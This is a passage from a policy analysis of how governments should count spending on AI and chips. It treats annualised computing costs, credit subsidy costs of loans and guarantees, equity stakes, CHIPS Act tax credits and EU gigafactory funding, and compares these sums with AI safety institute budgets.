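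If the UK's roughly £1 billion for computing all goes on machines with a six-year life, they cost £188 million a year, compared with £250 million when the sum is divided by four. This lowers the industrial side from £440 million to £378 million a year and the ratio from 7.3 to 6.3. Running costs of £62 million a year, if paid from outside the £2 billion, would cancel out the reduction.

The method can also understate a government's annual costs if it covers only new purchases. A country that bought a supercomputer three years ago is still using up its value, even though no payment appears in the current budget. A full annual figure should include a charge for every machine in use and leave out the purchase prices, which those charges already cover.

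### Why a safety institute has little to convert

Salaries buy work that an institute uses in the same year, so their cost is not spread over later years. Spreading the cost of equipment also changes the annual total little if the institute replaces some every year. Suppose an institute with £60 million a year spends £6 million of it on equipment that lasts four years. At 3.5 percent, the equipment bought in any one year costs £1.63 million a year over its four-year life. After four years the institute has four sets in use, which together cost £6.5 million a year. Adding the other £54 million of spending gives an annual cost of £60.5 million, almost the same as the budget.

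The same would be true of an industrial programme that bought an equal number of computers every year. Conversion makes a large difference only when a government buys a lot at once.

UK budget labels don't help identify which costs should be spread over several years. The Treasury classes research and development as capital spending, and its capital plans for DSIT's research total £58.5 billion over four years. DSIT gives the same figure as its research budget, and UK AISI's £240 million appears in those research plans. UK AISI's money therefore seems to count as capital, although the institute is staff-heavy. Spreading each year's £60 million over six years because of the label would greatly understate the institute's annual cost.

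If a safety institute builds its own facilities, its setup costs need to be converted to annual sums. If the facilities in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for an enlarged CAISI lasted ten years, the setup would cost $19–33 million a year at a 3.5 percent rate. With running costs, the centre would cost $86–188 million a year, less than half of what it would need in its first year if it paid all the setup costs at once.

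Annual costs also make it possible to split the cost of a shared computer between the industrial and safety sides. If a safety institute used 5 percent of the invented machine, its share would be about £9.5 million a year. Moving that sum to the safety side would lower the ratio from 3.2 to 2.6.

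## How much of a loan, guarantee or equity stake is public spending?

Counting a loan at face value overstates its cost, because most of the money comes back with interest. The US budget did this too before the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, when it recorded loans on a cash basis. A new loan counted in full when the money went out, while a guarantee seemed to cost nothing until a borrower defaulted. The Act made the two comparable, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* (2022). Agencies now record the credit subsidy cost when they commit the money:

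credit subsidy cost = present value of money paid out − present value of expected payments back

The *Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990*, in the Treasury Department's text, counts principal, interest and fees as payments back to the government, adjusted for expected defaults and for money recovered from borrowers who default. It excludes the cost of running the loan programme. Agencies use the Treasury rate for securities of similar maturity as the discount rate.

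### One loan, step by step

Suppose the US government borrows at 4 percent and lends $1 billion for ten years at 2 percent. The borrower pays interest each year and repays the $1 billion at the end.

1. The borrower pays $20 million a year in interest. At 4 percent, the ten payments are worth $162.2 million today.
2. The final repayment is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ = $675.6 million today.
3. Together the payments are worth $837.8 million, so the loan costs $1,000 million − $837.8 million = $162.2 million.

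The cost equals the value of the interest only because the borrower pays exactly half the government's own rate.

If the government also expects to lose 5 percent of every payment, the payments are worth $795.9 million and the cost rises to $204.1 million. Charging about 4.65 percent instead of 2 percent would reduce the cost to zero, because the extra interest would cover the expected losses. Above that rate the cost is negative, and the government records a gain in its budget on the day of the loan.

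Even risky loans often have an estimated cost to the government of zero. The White House budget office's *Federal Credit Supplement* (2026) puts the 2026 cost at zero for one type of Energy Department loan, section 1703. It projects that borrowers will default on 24.8 percent of payments, but the interest margin offsets the losses left after recoveries, with each equal to 8.38 percent of the lending. The office describes the estimate as notional because each contract's terms determine the final subsidy rate.

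The same document gives the lending planned for 2027 and the subsidy rate, which is the cost as a share of the loan. Multiplying the two gives the cost:

| Programme | Planned loans, 2027 | Subsidy rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to chip manufacturers under the CHIPS Act | $300 million | 3.11% | $9 million |
| Energy Department, section 1703 | $6 billion | 3.33% | $200 million |
| Energy Department, section 1706 | $70 billion | 0.00% | $0 |
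| Defence supply chains (needs new legislation) | $40 billion | 9.98% | $4.0 billion |

The largest programme by face value has no recorded cost. The subsidy rates used to calculate recorded costs are first estimates, and agencies revise them every year as borrowers repay or default.

### Guarantees

If the government guarantees a $1 billion loan from a private bank and expects to pay out 5 percent of it, its expected loss is $50 million. A 1 percent fee from the borrower brings in $10 million, so the guarantee costs about $40 million, ignoring timing. If the government received the fee at the start and paid all the losses five years later, the cost discounted at 4 percent a year would be about $31 million.

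Fees can cover the whole expected loss on a guarantee. OMB's 2026 estimate for the main US programme that guarantees small-business loans puts losses at 4.50 percent of lending and fees at 4.51 percent, so the estimated cost rounds to zero.

The $40 million is an average across possible outcomes. The government will probably pay nothing on any single guarantee, but it could lose several hundred million dollars. An average is a more reliable estimate of actual losses for a programme with hundreds of borrowers than for one that backs a few large data centres, which could all fail together if demand for AI fell.

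### Treasury rates or market rates

Private investors want extra interest for risk, beyond what covers average losses, because defaults tend to come during recessions, when losses hurt most. If investors would charge 7 percent for the invented loan, its promised payments are worth $648.8 million to them and the loan costs $351.2 million. The 7 percent already allows for defaults, so subtracting the 5 percent loss would count defaults twice. Of the $351 million, about $162 million comes from the low interest rate, $42 million from expected losses and $147 million from the extra interest investors want for risk.

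This second method is fair-value accounting, which prices a loan as a competitive market would. For business loans, CBO does this by multiplying expected losses by a "loss multiple" while still discounting at Treasury rates. A multiple of about 4.5 would produce the $351 million.

The two methods give very different results for federal credit programmes. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion of planned loans and guarantees, mostly for mortgages. At Treasury rates they save the government $15.3 billion, and at fair value they cost $51.9 billion. Loans and guarantees to businesses, the closest category to AI infrastructure, total $226 billion. They cost $0.2 billion (0.1 percent of the lending) at Treasury rates and $19.0 billion (8.4 percent) at fair value. The Energy Department's section 1703 and 1706 loans alone cost about $0.2 billion at Treasury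 rates and $7.1 billion at fair value.

CBO prefers fair value because it is more comprehensive. Supporters of fair value argue that the budget should reflect market risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*. Taxpayers bear that risk because they have to cover the losses in a recession. The fair-value cost exceeds the Treasury-rate cost by $60–92 billion in every year from 2023 to 2026, in 2023 dollars, according to figures in *Hidden Liabilities Misleading Credit Accounting Fuels Federal Deficits* by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending.

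Opponents, including the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a US think tank, reply that fair value adds a cost the Treasury never pays. If the hypothetical loan performs exactly as expected, the government loses $204 million in present value, and the other $147 million never adds to its borrowing. They also object to treating credit differently from other spending, since the budget adds no risk charge for unemployment benefits, which also rise in recessions.

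The disagreement is about whether bearing risk is a cost. The Treasury-rate method estimates how much money the government will lose, while fair value estimates what a private lender would need to be paid to make the same loan. The Treasury-rate figure is more comparable to a safety institute's budget, because that budget is money the government spends. Fair value better measures how much help a company receives, and is a reasonable upper estimate of public cost.

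### Grant equivalents in Europe and in foreign aid

The EU limits state aid because subsidies can distort competition, so it measures what a loan is worth to the recipient. This measure, the gross grant equivalent, is the size of the grant that would have given the company the same benefit, before tax.

For a loan, the European Commission compares the interest rate the company pays with a reference rate. Under a 2008 notice, the reference rate is a base rate plus a margin of 0.6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the company's credit rating and collateral. The Commission then discounts the yearly saving at the base rate plus one percentage point. If the base rate is 3 percent and the margin is 4 points, a company borrowing €1 billion at 2 percent saves €50 million a year. Discounted at 4 percent over ten years, that saving is worth €406 million. This is higher than the fair-value figure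 of 351 million, which also assumes a market rate of 7 percent, because the Commission discounts the saving at a lower rate.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses grant equivalents to count foreign aid. Until 2018 its members could count a sufficiently cheap loan at full face value and subtract principal repayments later. They now count only the grant equivalent, using discount rates of 9 percent for the poorest countries, 7 percent for lower-middle-income countries and 6 percent for upper-middle-income ones. At the 9 percent discount rate, the invented loan has a grant equivalent of $449 million, or 44.9 percent of its face value. Loans to the poorest countries need a grant equivalent of at least 45 percent to count as aid, so this one would count for nothing. With an interest rate of 1.9 percent, it would count for $456 million.

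| Method | Result for a loan of 1,000 million |
|---|---|
| Face value | 1,000 |
| US budget, with 5% expected loss | 204 |
| Fair value, at 7% | 351 |
| EU gross grant equivalent | 406 |
| OECD, 9% discount rate | 449, but below the threshold |

Two governments could make the same loan to an AI company and publish spending figures that differ by a factor of two, even if neither used the loan's face value.

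### The US CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 supports semiconductor manufacturing and research in the US. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023) gives its total as $52.7 billion. All of it is appropriated public money, so the total needs less correction than most. The amounts and years below come from *Public Law 117–167* (2022), which contains the Act.

| Part | Amount | Fiscal years |
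|---|---|---|
| Incentives for factories | $39.0 billion | 2022–2026 |
| Research and development | $11.0 billion | 2022–2026 |
| Defence fund | $2.0 billion | 2023–2027 |
| International supply-chain security | $0.5 billion | 2023–2027 |
| Workforce training | $0.2 billion | 2023–2027 |

Congress provided $24 billion for 2022, between $6.7 billion and $7.5 billion for each of the next four years, and $0.55 billion for 2027. The six-year average of $8.8 billion doesn't match the amount for any single year. The Senate Commerce Committee gives a total of $54.2 billion, which includes money for wireless supply chains. Neither that total nor the yearly amounts include the tax credit for chip factories.

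The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department use up to $6 billion of the factory money for the cost of loans and guarantees. That $6 billion may support loans with a total principal of up to $75 billion, which implies an average subsidy rate of 8 percent. Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes the provision as up to $6 billion "as direct loans or loan guarantees", which could be read as a lending limit of $6 billion rather than $75 billion. Counting the $75 billion of principal instead of the $6 billion would raise the Act's total to $121.7 billion without adding any public money.

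Commerce has used little of this authority. By July 2025 it had awarded $30.9 billion in direct funding to 19 companies and $5.5 billion in loans to two of them, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The cost of those loans depends on the method:

| Method | Cost of the $5.5 billion in loans |
|---|---|
| Face value | $5,500 million |
| CBO's average fair-value rate for business loans, 8.4% | $462 million |
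| OMB's rate for CHIPS loans in 2026, 3.10% | $171 million |

Using face value instead of the OMB rate would make the loans look 32 times as expensive. Neither rate was calculated for these two loans, and their actual cost may be negative. OpenOMB, a website that republishes OMB's decisions on when agencies may spend their money, lists a payment of $58.8 million "to receipt account" on its *CHIPS Direct Loan Financing Account* page. Loan accounts make such payments when the expected repayments are worth more than the loan, so the government seems to expect a gain of about 1.1 percent.

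OpenOMB also shows a similar entry for a third loan, of $1.3 billion. The entry is for $79.5 million, or 6.1 percent of the loan. OMB (2026) recorded its decision on that loan in a file dated 14 May. If both payments represent expected gains, the three loans would add $6.8 billion to a headline total but appear in the budget as a gain of $138 million.

Direct funding is so much larger than lending that the choice of method barely affects the total. Commerce's awards cost $36.4 billion with the loans at face value, $31.1 billion at OMB's rate and $31.4 billion at fair value. The share of the programme counted as AI spending matters more. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 59 percent of the award money is for leading-edge logic chips, a category that includes AI processors but also chips for phones and ordinary computers.

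### Japan's ¥10 trillion

Japan's cabinet adopted a plan in November 2024 to provide at least ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors over the seven years to fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion is for subsidies and research contracts. The other ¥4 trillion or more is financial support, such as share purchases and loan guarantees.

The government funds Rapidus, a new chipmaker, through both research contracts and equity. The contracts awarded so far are worth well over ¥1 trillion, and the fiscal 2025 budget included another ¥100 billion to buy shares.

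The subsidies and contracts cost their full ¥6 trillion. The cost of the rest depends on its mix and on how well the companies do:

| Assumed cost of the ¥4 trillion | Total public cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the government recovers everything) | ¥6.0 trillion | ¥0.86 trillion |
| 4% (all guarantees like the invented one) | ¥6.2 trillion | ¥0.88 trillion |
| 35% (all loans like the invented one, at fair value) | ¥7.4 trillion | ¥1.06 trillion |
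| 100% (the government loses everything) | ¥10.0 trillion | ¥1.43 trillion |

Even if the government recovered all of its financial support, the plan would still cost 60 percent of the announced total. On the same assumption, a US programme made up mostly of section 1706 loans would cost almost nothing.

### Equity stakes

The US budget normally records the full price of shares when the government buys them and the proceeds of a sale when they arrive. In the year of purchase, buying shares therefore adds as much to recorded spending as a grant of the same amount.

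That treatment makes sense for measuring cash paid out, but not for measuring cost. If the government pays $100 million for shares that other investors would also buy for $100 million, it has exchanged one asset for another and the company has received no subsidy. If the shares are worth only $70 million, the grant equivalent is $30 million. Similarly, under EU state-aid law, an investment contains no aid if a private investor would have accepted the same terms, which is simple to show when private investors buy in at the same time and price.

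Intel's case is unusual because the government had already promised the money as a grant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company won about $7.9 billion in CHIPS funding in November 2024, plus roughly $3 billion for a secure supply of defence chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion of the combined amount in return for a 9.9 percent stake. It would pay $5.7 billion as soon as practicable and the other $3.2 billion under the terms of the defence programme.

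Intel announced that the government would pay $20.47 a share for 433.3 million shares. The shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion, $1.9 billion more than the agreed price. At that value, the purchase had no net cost to the government, whereas a grant of the same size would have cost $8.9 billion. Every $1 change in the share price changes the stake's value by $433 million, and a government trying to sell almost a tenth of a company would probably push the price down.

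The government gained shares but gave up a legal claim to finished factories, because Intel no longer has to meet the project milestones in its original contract. Intel also warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could void the arrangement.

Some deals combine direct funding, a loan and an equity stake. In January 2026 the Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter of intent to give USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, $277 million in direct funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for equity. The headline total would be almost $1.6 billion. The cost to the government would be the direct funding plus the subsidy cost of the loan, minus the value of the shares.

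The UK's Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million, is harder to assess because young AI companies usually have no market share price. At least £30 million of its money is for fellowships and for recruiting researchers, which leaves up to £470 million. Suppose the unit spent all of that on shares and sold them after ten years. At the Treasury's 3.5 percent discount rate, and in constant prices, the result would depend on the sale:

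| Sale proceeds after ten years | Value today | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| £663 million | £470 million | £0 |
| £470 million | £333 million | £137 million |
| £235 million | £167 million | £303 million |
| Nothing | £0 | £470 million |

The UK's ratio of 7.3 counts the unit's money in full. Counting only these costs would reduce it to 5.4 if the unit broke even, 5.9 if it recovered only its original investment and 6.6 if it recovered half of that investment.

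Most of the start-ups may fail while one or two repay the whole fund, so nobody will know the true cost for years. In the UK's official measures of the public finances, buying shares at a fair price doesn't add to borrowing, and the debt measure the Treasury adopted in October 2024 subtracts the value of the shares from what the government owes. The headline total still includes the full £500 million.

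## How should tax credits be counted?

A government can support an industry by taxing it less as well as by paying it money. US law calls the lost revenue a tax expenditure, whether it comes from a credit, deduction, exemption, lower rate or deferred tax, according to the Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*. In fiscal 2026, US tax expenditures come to $2.3 trillion, more than all the spending Congress appropriates each year, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*.

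Unlike an appropriation, which sets an amount of money, a tax credit usually sets only a rate, and its cost depends on how much companies invest. Any company that qualifies can claim it, so many credits have no limit on their total cost, and they continue without an annual vote. Officials publish an estimate of the cost and revise it as companies change their plans or Congress changes the rate.

### Revenue forgone, outlay equivalent and present value

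Revenue forgone is the tax a company would owe under normal rules minus the tax it pays, assuming it behaves the same way in both cases. If a chipmaker buys $1 billion of equipment and receives a 35 percent credit, the revenue forgone is $350 million. Abolishing the credit might raise less, because the chipmaker might then build abroad. The Treasury Department warns that its estimates do not account for such reactions. It also does not publish a total for all tax expenditures, because removing one changes the cost of others.

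The outlay equivalent of a tax credit is the taxable grant that would leave the company equally well off after tax. At a tax rate of 21 percent, a $100 million grant leaves $79 million, so a tax-free credit of $79 million has an outlay equivalent of $100 million. The credit still costs the public $79 million, as the grant would once the government collected $21 million in tax on it. Revenue forgone, here $79 million, is the better measure for comparison with a safety institute's budget. The outlay equivalent is useful for comparing a credit with grants, which budgets record before tax.

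Some reliefs only postpone tax, so the government's loss is the interest on money it receives late. Present value measures that loss. The Office of Management and Budget's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* calls the method particularly useful for such deferrals. The credit subsidy cost of a loan is calculated in a similar way.

### The US credit for chip factories

Section 48D of the US tax code, the advanced manufacturing investment credit, is the largest US tax relief aimed specifically at chip production. The CHIPS Act created it in 2022, separately from the Act's grants and loans. Chipmakers originally received 25 percent of what they spent on qualifying factories and equipment. A July 2025 tax law raised the rate to 35 percent for property that enters service after 31 December 2025.

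Companies must begin construction by 31 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's reference page on the law, *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*. Because the deadline is for starting construction, most of the cost comes later, when the factories open.

A company can take the credit even if it owes little tax. Suppose it owes $100 million and has earned a credit of $350 million. It can treat the credit as a tax payment, which means it has overpaid by $250 million and receives that sum in cash. The budget records $100 million as lower revenue and $250 million as an outlay. The Treasury puts these in different tables, and anyone who quotes only the revenue table misses a large part of the cost:

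| Fiscal year | Lower revenue | Cash payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.30 billion | $1.78 billion | $4.08 billion |
| 2027 | $5.79 billion | $3.68 billion | $9.47 billion |
| 2028 | $6.60 billion | $4.41 billion | $11.01 billion |
| 2029 | $6.30 billion | $4.29 billion | $10.59 billion |
| 2030 | $3.61 billion | $2.75 billion | $6.36 billion |
| 2031–2035 | −$1.53 billion | $0.83 billion | −$0.70 billion |
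| Total | $23.07 billion | $17.74 billion | $40.81 billion |

The revenue effect turns negative after 2030, which means the Treasury expects to collect slightly more tax than it would without the credit. The Treasury doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a company claiming the credit can deduct less of the factory's cost later.

The ten-year average is $4.1 billion a year, but almost nothing falls in the last five years. Over 2026–2030 the average is $8.3 billion.

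### How the estimates have moved

In 2022 CBO expected the original credit to cost $24.3 billion by 2031, including $22.1 billion by 2026, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*. It forecast that the annual cost would rise from $3.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $6.9 billion in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *CHIPS and Science Act*. The Treasury now expects the credit to cost $4.1 billion in 2026 and its annual cost to peak in 2028, so the total cost is higher than CBO forecast and is arriving later.

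The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the effect of tax bills for Congress, put the cost of the higher rate at $14.9 billion over 2025–2034. Eight days earlier, it had estimated $8.6 billion for the increase proposed in an earlier Senate draft.

Adding $14.9 billion to CBO's $24.3 billion gives $39.2 billion, close to the Treasury's $40.8 billion. The match is partly luck, because the three estimates cover different ten-year periods and use different forecasts of how much chipmakers will build.

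The Treasury also publishes conflicting figures for the cash payments. Its *Mandatory Funding Levels FY 2027* lists $2.24 billion, $3.66 billion and $4.69 billion, apparently for fiscal years 2025 to 2027, while its tax expenditure tables list $0.62 billion, $1.78 billion and $3.68 billion for those years. If the higher figures are right, the credit may cost more than $40.8 billion, or companies may be taking more of the same credit in cash and less as a lower tax bill. Replacing only the payments column could therefore count some money twice.

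Independent estimates are mostly higher. Good Jobs First, a US group that tracks company subsidies, estimated the credit at $40–50 billion when the rate was still 25 percent, which implies $160–200 billion of qualifying investment. At 35 percent, the same investment would earn $56–70 billion in credits.

Hufbauer and Hogan, in *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act*, put the whole CHIPS subsidy budget, including investment credits, at close to $200 billion. Subtracting the Act's $52.7 billion leaves about $147 billion. Companies would have to spend $420 billion on qualifying property to earn that much from a 35 percent credit. If the total also includes the Act's $75 billion of possible loans at face value, about $72 billion remains for the credit. Both figures are well above the Treasury's estimate, but they may be the credits chipmakers would earn by carrying out their announced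 plans, which companies often delay or shrink.

### What the credit does to the gap

Adding the Treasury's $40.8 billion to the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion raises the total by 77 percent, to $93.5 billion.

The effect on a single year can be much larger. The table takes the CHIPS appropriations from the Congressional Budget Office and divides by CAISI's $10 million, assuming that Congress renews this sum for 2027:

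| Fiscal year | CHIPS appropriation | Section 48D | Ratio without the credit | Ratio with the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $7.15 billion | $4.08 billion | 715 | 1,123 |
| 2027 | $0.55 billion | $9.47 billion | 55 | 1,002 |

Federal support for chipmaking falls by 11 percent in 2027 if the tax credit is included, and by 92 percent if only appropriations are counted. If CAISI received the $27 million that the President requested, the ratio of 2027 chipmaking support to CAISI's budget would be 371 with the credit and 20 without it.

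These ratios cover all chipmaking. If leading-edge logic chips received 59 percent of the credit, the same share they received of the CHIPS awards, their portion would cost $24.1 billion over the ten years.

Counting tax credits widens the gap between AI investment and safety budgets only if the investment total leaves them out. Some announced totals already include the credits. Others include the full price of a private factory, part of which the credit covers, so adding the credit would count that money twice.

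### Full expensing of AI servers

Companies pay tax on profit, so they can deduct the cost of equipment from their income. They normally spread the deduction over several years as the equipment loses value. Under full expensing, they deduct the whole price in the first year. The July 2025 law made this permanent for most business equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, including AI servers.

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers, pays tax at 21 percent and has enough profit to use every deduction. It deducts $10 billion in total and saves $2.1 billion in tax under every method, but the timing differs. The table assumes that tax is due at the end of each year and uses a 5 percent discount rate. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

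| Year | Tax saved with full expensing | Tax saved over five equal years | Extra cost to the Treasury | Present value of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.600 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.381 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.363 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.346 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.329 |
| Total | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 | 0.182 |

The Treasury collects $1.68 billion less in the first year and gets all of it back over the next four, but the delay costs it about $0.18 billion. The ratio of lost revenue to a $10 million safety budget is therefore 168 in the first year, −42 in each of the next four, and 18 in present value.

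The $0.18 billion benefit depends on the interest rate and on how long the servers last. It is $0.12 billion at 3 percent and $0.27 billion at 8 percent. If the servers lose all their value in three years instead of five, the normal deduction is also faster, so the benefit at 5 percent falls to $0.09 billion.

If a company buys $10 billion of servers every year, the extra cost to the Treasury is $1.68 billion in the first year, $1.26 billion in the second, $0.84 billion in the third, $0.42 billion in the fourth and nothing after that. The cost falls because the company has already used up the deductions on its earlier purchases. By the end of the fourth year the Treasury has collected $4.2 billion less in total, and the shortfall lasts as long as the purchases continue. If purchases grow each year, the annual cost never reaches zero.

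The official estimates for the whole economy show a similar pattern. The Joint Committee on Taxation expects full expensing to cost $65.1 billion in 2026 and $65.2 billion in 2027, then less each year until it costs $15.9 billion in 2034. The total over 2025–2034 is $362.7 billion, with 36 percent of it in the first two full years.

The Treasury Department publishes both the cash cost and the present value of accelerated depreciation for machinery and equipment, a category that includes expensing. The cash cost is $47.7 billion in 2025 and $81.7 billion in 2026, while the present value of the relief on 2025 purchases is $52.8 billion. Quoting the 2026 cash cost instead of the 2025 figure would make the relief look 71 percent larger, although much of that increase is tax that companies will pay later.

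None of these figures separates AI servers from tractors, machine tools or office computers, so calculating the AI share requires estimating how much AI equipment companies bought and applying a calculation like the one above.

### State tax exemptions for data centres

Many US states exempt data centres from sales tax on the equipment they buy. A state with a 6 percent sales tax gives up $600 million if it exempts the same $10 billion of servers. That is more than three times the present value of full expensing, because the state never collects the money. The company receives the exemption again when it replaces the servers.

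Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the US. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, puts the cost of the state's data centre tax exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023, about 93 times CAISI's $10 million. Much of the equipment ran ordinary cloud services, so counting the whole sum as AI support would be wrong.

Like forecasts for section 48D, forecasts for these exemptions can be badly wrong because the law sets a rate and companies decide how much to buy. Texas first expected its exemption to cost $130 million in fiscal 2025 and later raised the estimate to $1 billion.

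No reliable national total exists for these tax breaks. Some states publish no estimate of what their tax exemption costs, and others publish a single total without naming the companies that benefit or separating AI from other computing. Local property-tax deals add to the cost and are even harder to trace. Adding up the published figures gives only a minimum, because it counts states that report nothing as zero.

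How much of a sales tax exemption counts as a subsidy is also debatable. Many economists think sales tax should fall on consumers and not on the equipment businesses use, and states often exempt factory machinery for that reason. A state that exempts all business equipment gives data centres no special treatment, but if it exempts computers in large data centres while taxing other companies' computers, the tax those data centres avoid is support for them.

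### Which reliefs belong in the comparison

There is a good case for leaving general tax rules out of AI spending. Congress didn't write full expensing for AI companies, and a bakery that buys an oven can use it too. If general rules counted, the AI total would rise whenever AI companies bought more equipment, even if the government had made no decision about AI. Safety budgets would need the same treatment, since AI companies can also deduct the cost of their safety research.

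A general tax rule can still help one industry far more than others. AI companies buy unusually large amounts of short-lived equipment, and lawmakers may know this when they vote. That is a reason to report the benefit to AI companies, but it doesn't make the rule an AI programme.

The Treasury Department draws a similar line with two baselines. Its "normal tax" baseline is a broad tax on income, so faster depreciation counts as a tax expenditure. Under its "reference tax law" baseline, only special exceptions that work like spending programmes count, so the cost of faster depreciation is zero. Section 48D counts under both baselines. The general research credit, worth $36.5 billion in 2026, also counts under both because it rewards one kind of activity. The Treasury's test alone is therefore too broad for an AI comparison, which also needs a test of who can claim the relief.

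A workable rule is to include a tax relief in the main industrial figure if it is an exception to the normal tax rules and the law reserves it for AI, chips or data centres. A relief that the government lists as part of an AI programme should also count, because the headline total already includes it. General reliefs belong on a separate line, which should include only the part that AI companies receive.

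| Relief | Where it goes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 48D | Main figure, labelled as chip support | Lower revenue plus cash payments, year by year |
| State sales-tax exemptions for data centres | Main figure if it covers all levels of government, otherwise a separate line | Sales tax not collected, as a minimum |
| General research credit | Separate line | AI companies' share of the revenue lost |
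| Full expensing | Separate line | Present value of the delay on AI equipment |

CAISI's $10 million budget is federal, so comparing it with a total that includes state exemptions, such as Virginia's $928 million, would count state support on only one side. A comparison of all public support for AI would also have to include any money that states spend on AI safety.

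## How much of the private investment in a total is due to the government?

Governments often announce their own spending together with the private investment they expect to accompany it. Dividing that total by the public money in it gives the leverage ratio, so a €10 billion scheme with €2 billion of public money has a leverage ratio of 5. The ratio does not show how much of the other €8 billion was invested because of the public money. The part that would not have been invested otherwise is called additionality.

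### InvestAI, from €200 billion to €1 billion

InvestAI's €200 billion total, announced in February 2025, covers five years. According to Science|Business, a European research-policy news service, investors pledged €150 billion of it through a group called the EU AI Champions Initiative, and the EU planned to invest the other €50 billion.

Only one part of the €50 billion had a stated purpose and amount. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), €20 billion would go into a fund for four AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The fund would be "layered", with some shares riskier than others, and the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors. Such a fund can also hold private money, so even the €20 billion may not have been entirely public.

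The public money was also not new. The initial funding came from existing EU programmes, including Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and the Digital Europe Programme. Member states could add money from their regional development funds. A spokesperson for DigitalEurope, an industry association, told Science|Business that "none of it" was fresh. Moving €1 billion from other research to gigafactories still raises AI spending by €1 billion, so it belongs in a comparison with safety budgets, even though total EU spending stays the same.

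By July 2026 the plan had grown to seven gigafactories, but with less public money. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion programme, with about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion expected from private investors. The Commission had originally wanted to invest €20 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

The EU's share of the €10 billion is at most €5 billion. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers, runs the competition. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets a ceiling of €500 million for each of four medium-sized sites and €1 billion for each of three large ones. Only €1 billion of the €5 billion is firmly committed. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts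 in 2028.

| What is counted | Total | Average over five years |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI as announced | €200 billion | €40 billion a year |
| Without the private pledge | €50 billion | €10 billion a year |
| Gigafactory fund, as announced in 2025 | €20 billion | €4 billion a year |
| EU and national money in the 2026 call | about €10 billion | €2 billion a year |
| EU share of that | up to €5 billion | €1 billion a year |
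| EU money with a firm commitment | €1 billion | €0.2 billion a year |

Going from €50 billion to €20 billion limits the comparison to gigafactories. It doesn't remove private money, since the other €30 billion may be public too. The EU AI Office has no separate safety budget to compare with these sums. If it did, a ratio based on the top row would be 200 times as large as one based on the bottom row.

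The public payments will also arrive later than a five-year average implies. A site has up to 18 months after the contract to start operating, and five years of payments begin once it does. If EuroHPC JU signed a contract in March 2027 and the site took the full 18 months, payments would run from September 2028 to September 2033. Only 17 of those 60 months fall before February 2030, five years after the InvestAI announcement. If every site followed that timetable and the payments were even, the EU would pay about €280 million of its firm €1 billion by then.

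### Who pays for a gigafactory

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* limits the EU's contribution to 17 percent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. One or more participating countries must at least match it. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest and all the running costs.

If the countries match the EU's contribution, public money covers up to 34 percent of the computing equipment, but a smaller share of the whole site. *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg's summary of another publication's reporting, gives a narrower limit, saying the money covers only AI chips and not buildings, network connections, software, staff or electricity.

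EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion. Suppose one costs €5 billion, of which €3.5 billion is for computing equipment:

- The EU pays up to 17 percent of €3.5 billion, or €595 million.
- Member states match it with another €595 million.
- The consortium pays the other €3.81 billion and the running costs.

Public money then covers 24 percent of the construction cost. The EU would reach its €1 billion ceiling for a large site only if the equipment cost at least €5.9 billion.

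The same 17 percent limit largely explains the €30 billion total. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion, consortia would have to invest at least €29.4 billion in computing equipment (5 ÷ 0.17). If member states contribute another €5 billion, the leverage ratio must be at least 2.9. The announced ratio of 3 is therefore close to the legal minimum and isn't evidence that private investors will provide the money.

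EU, national and private money are also hard to separate. The regulation lets member states pay their share from EU recovery or regional funds, so part of the "national" half could come from the EU. Some of the consortium's money could also be public. Spain's consortium includes the Spanish and Catalan governments alongside Banco Santander, Telefónica and other companies, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. If those governments invest in the site, their money would be in addition to the public contribution the regulation requires.

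The new total can also include earlier EU support. If an existing "AI factory", one of the smaller computing centres the EU already funds, expands into a gigafactory, the support it has already received counts toward the EU's contribution.

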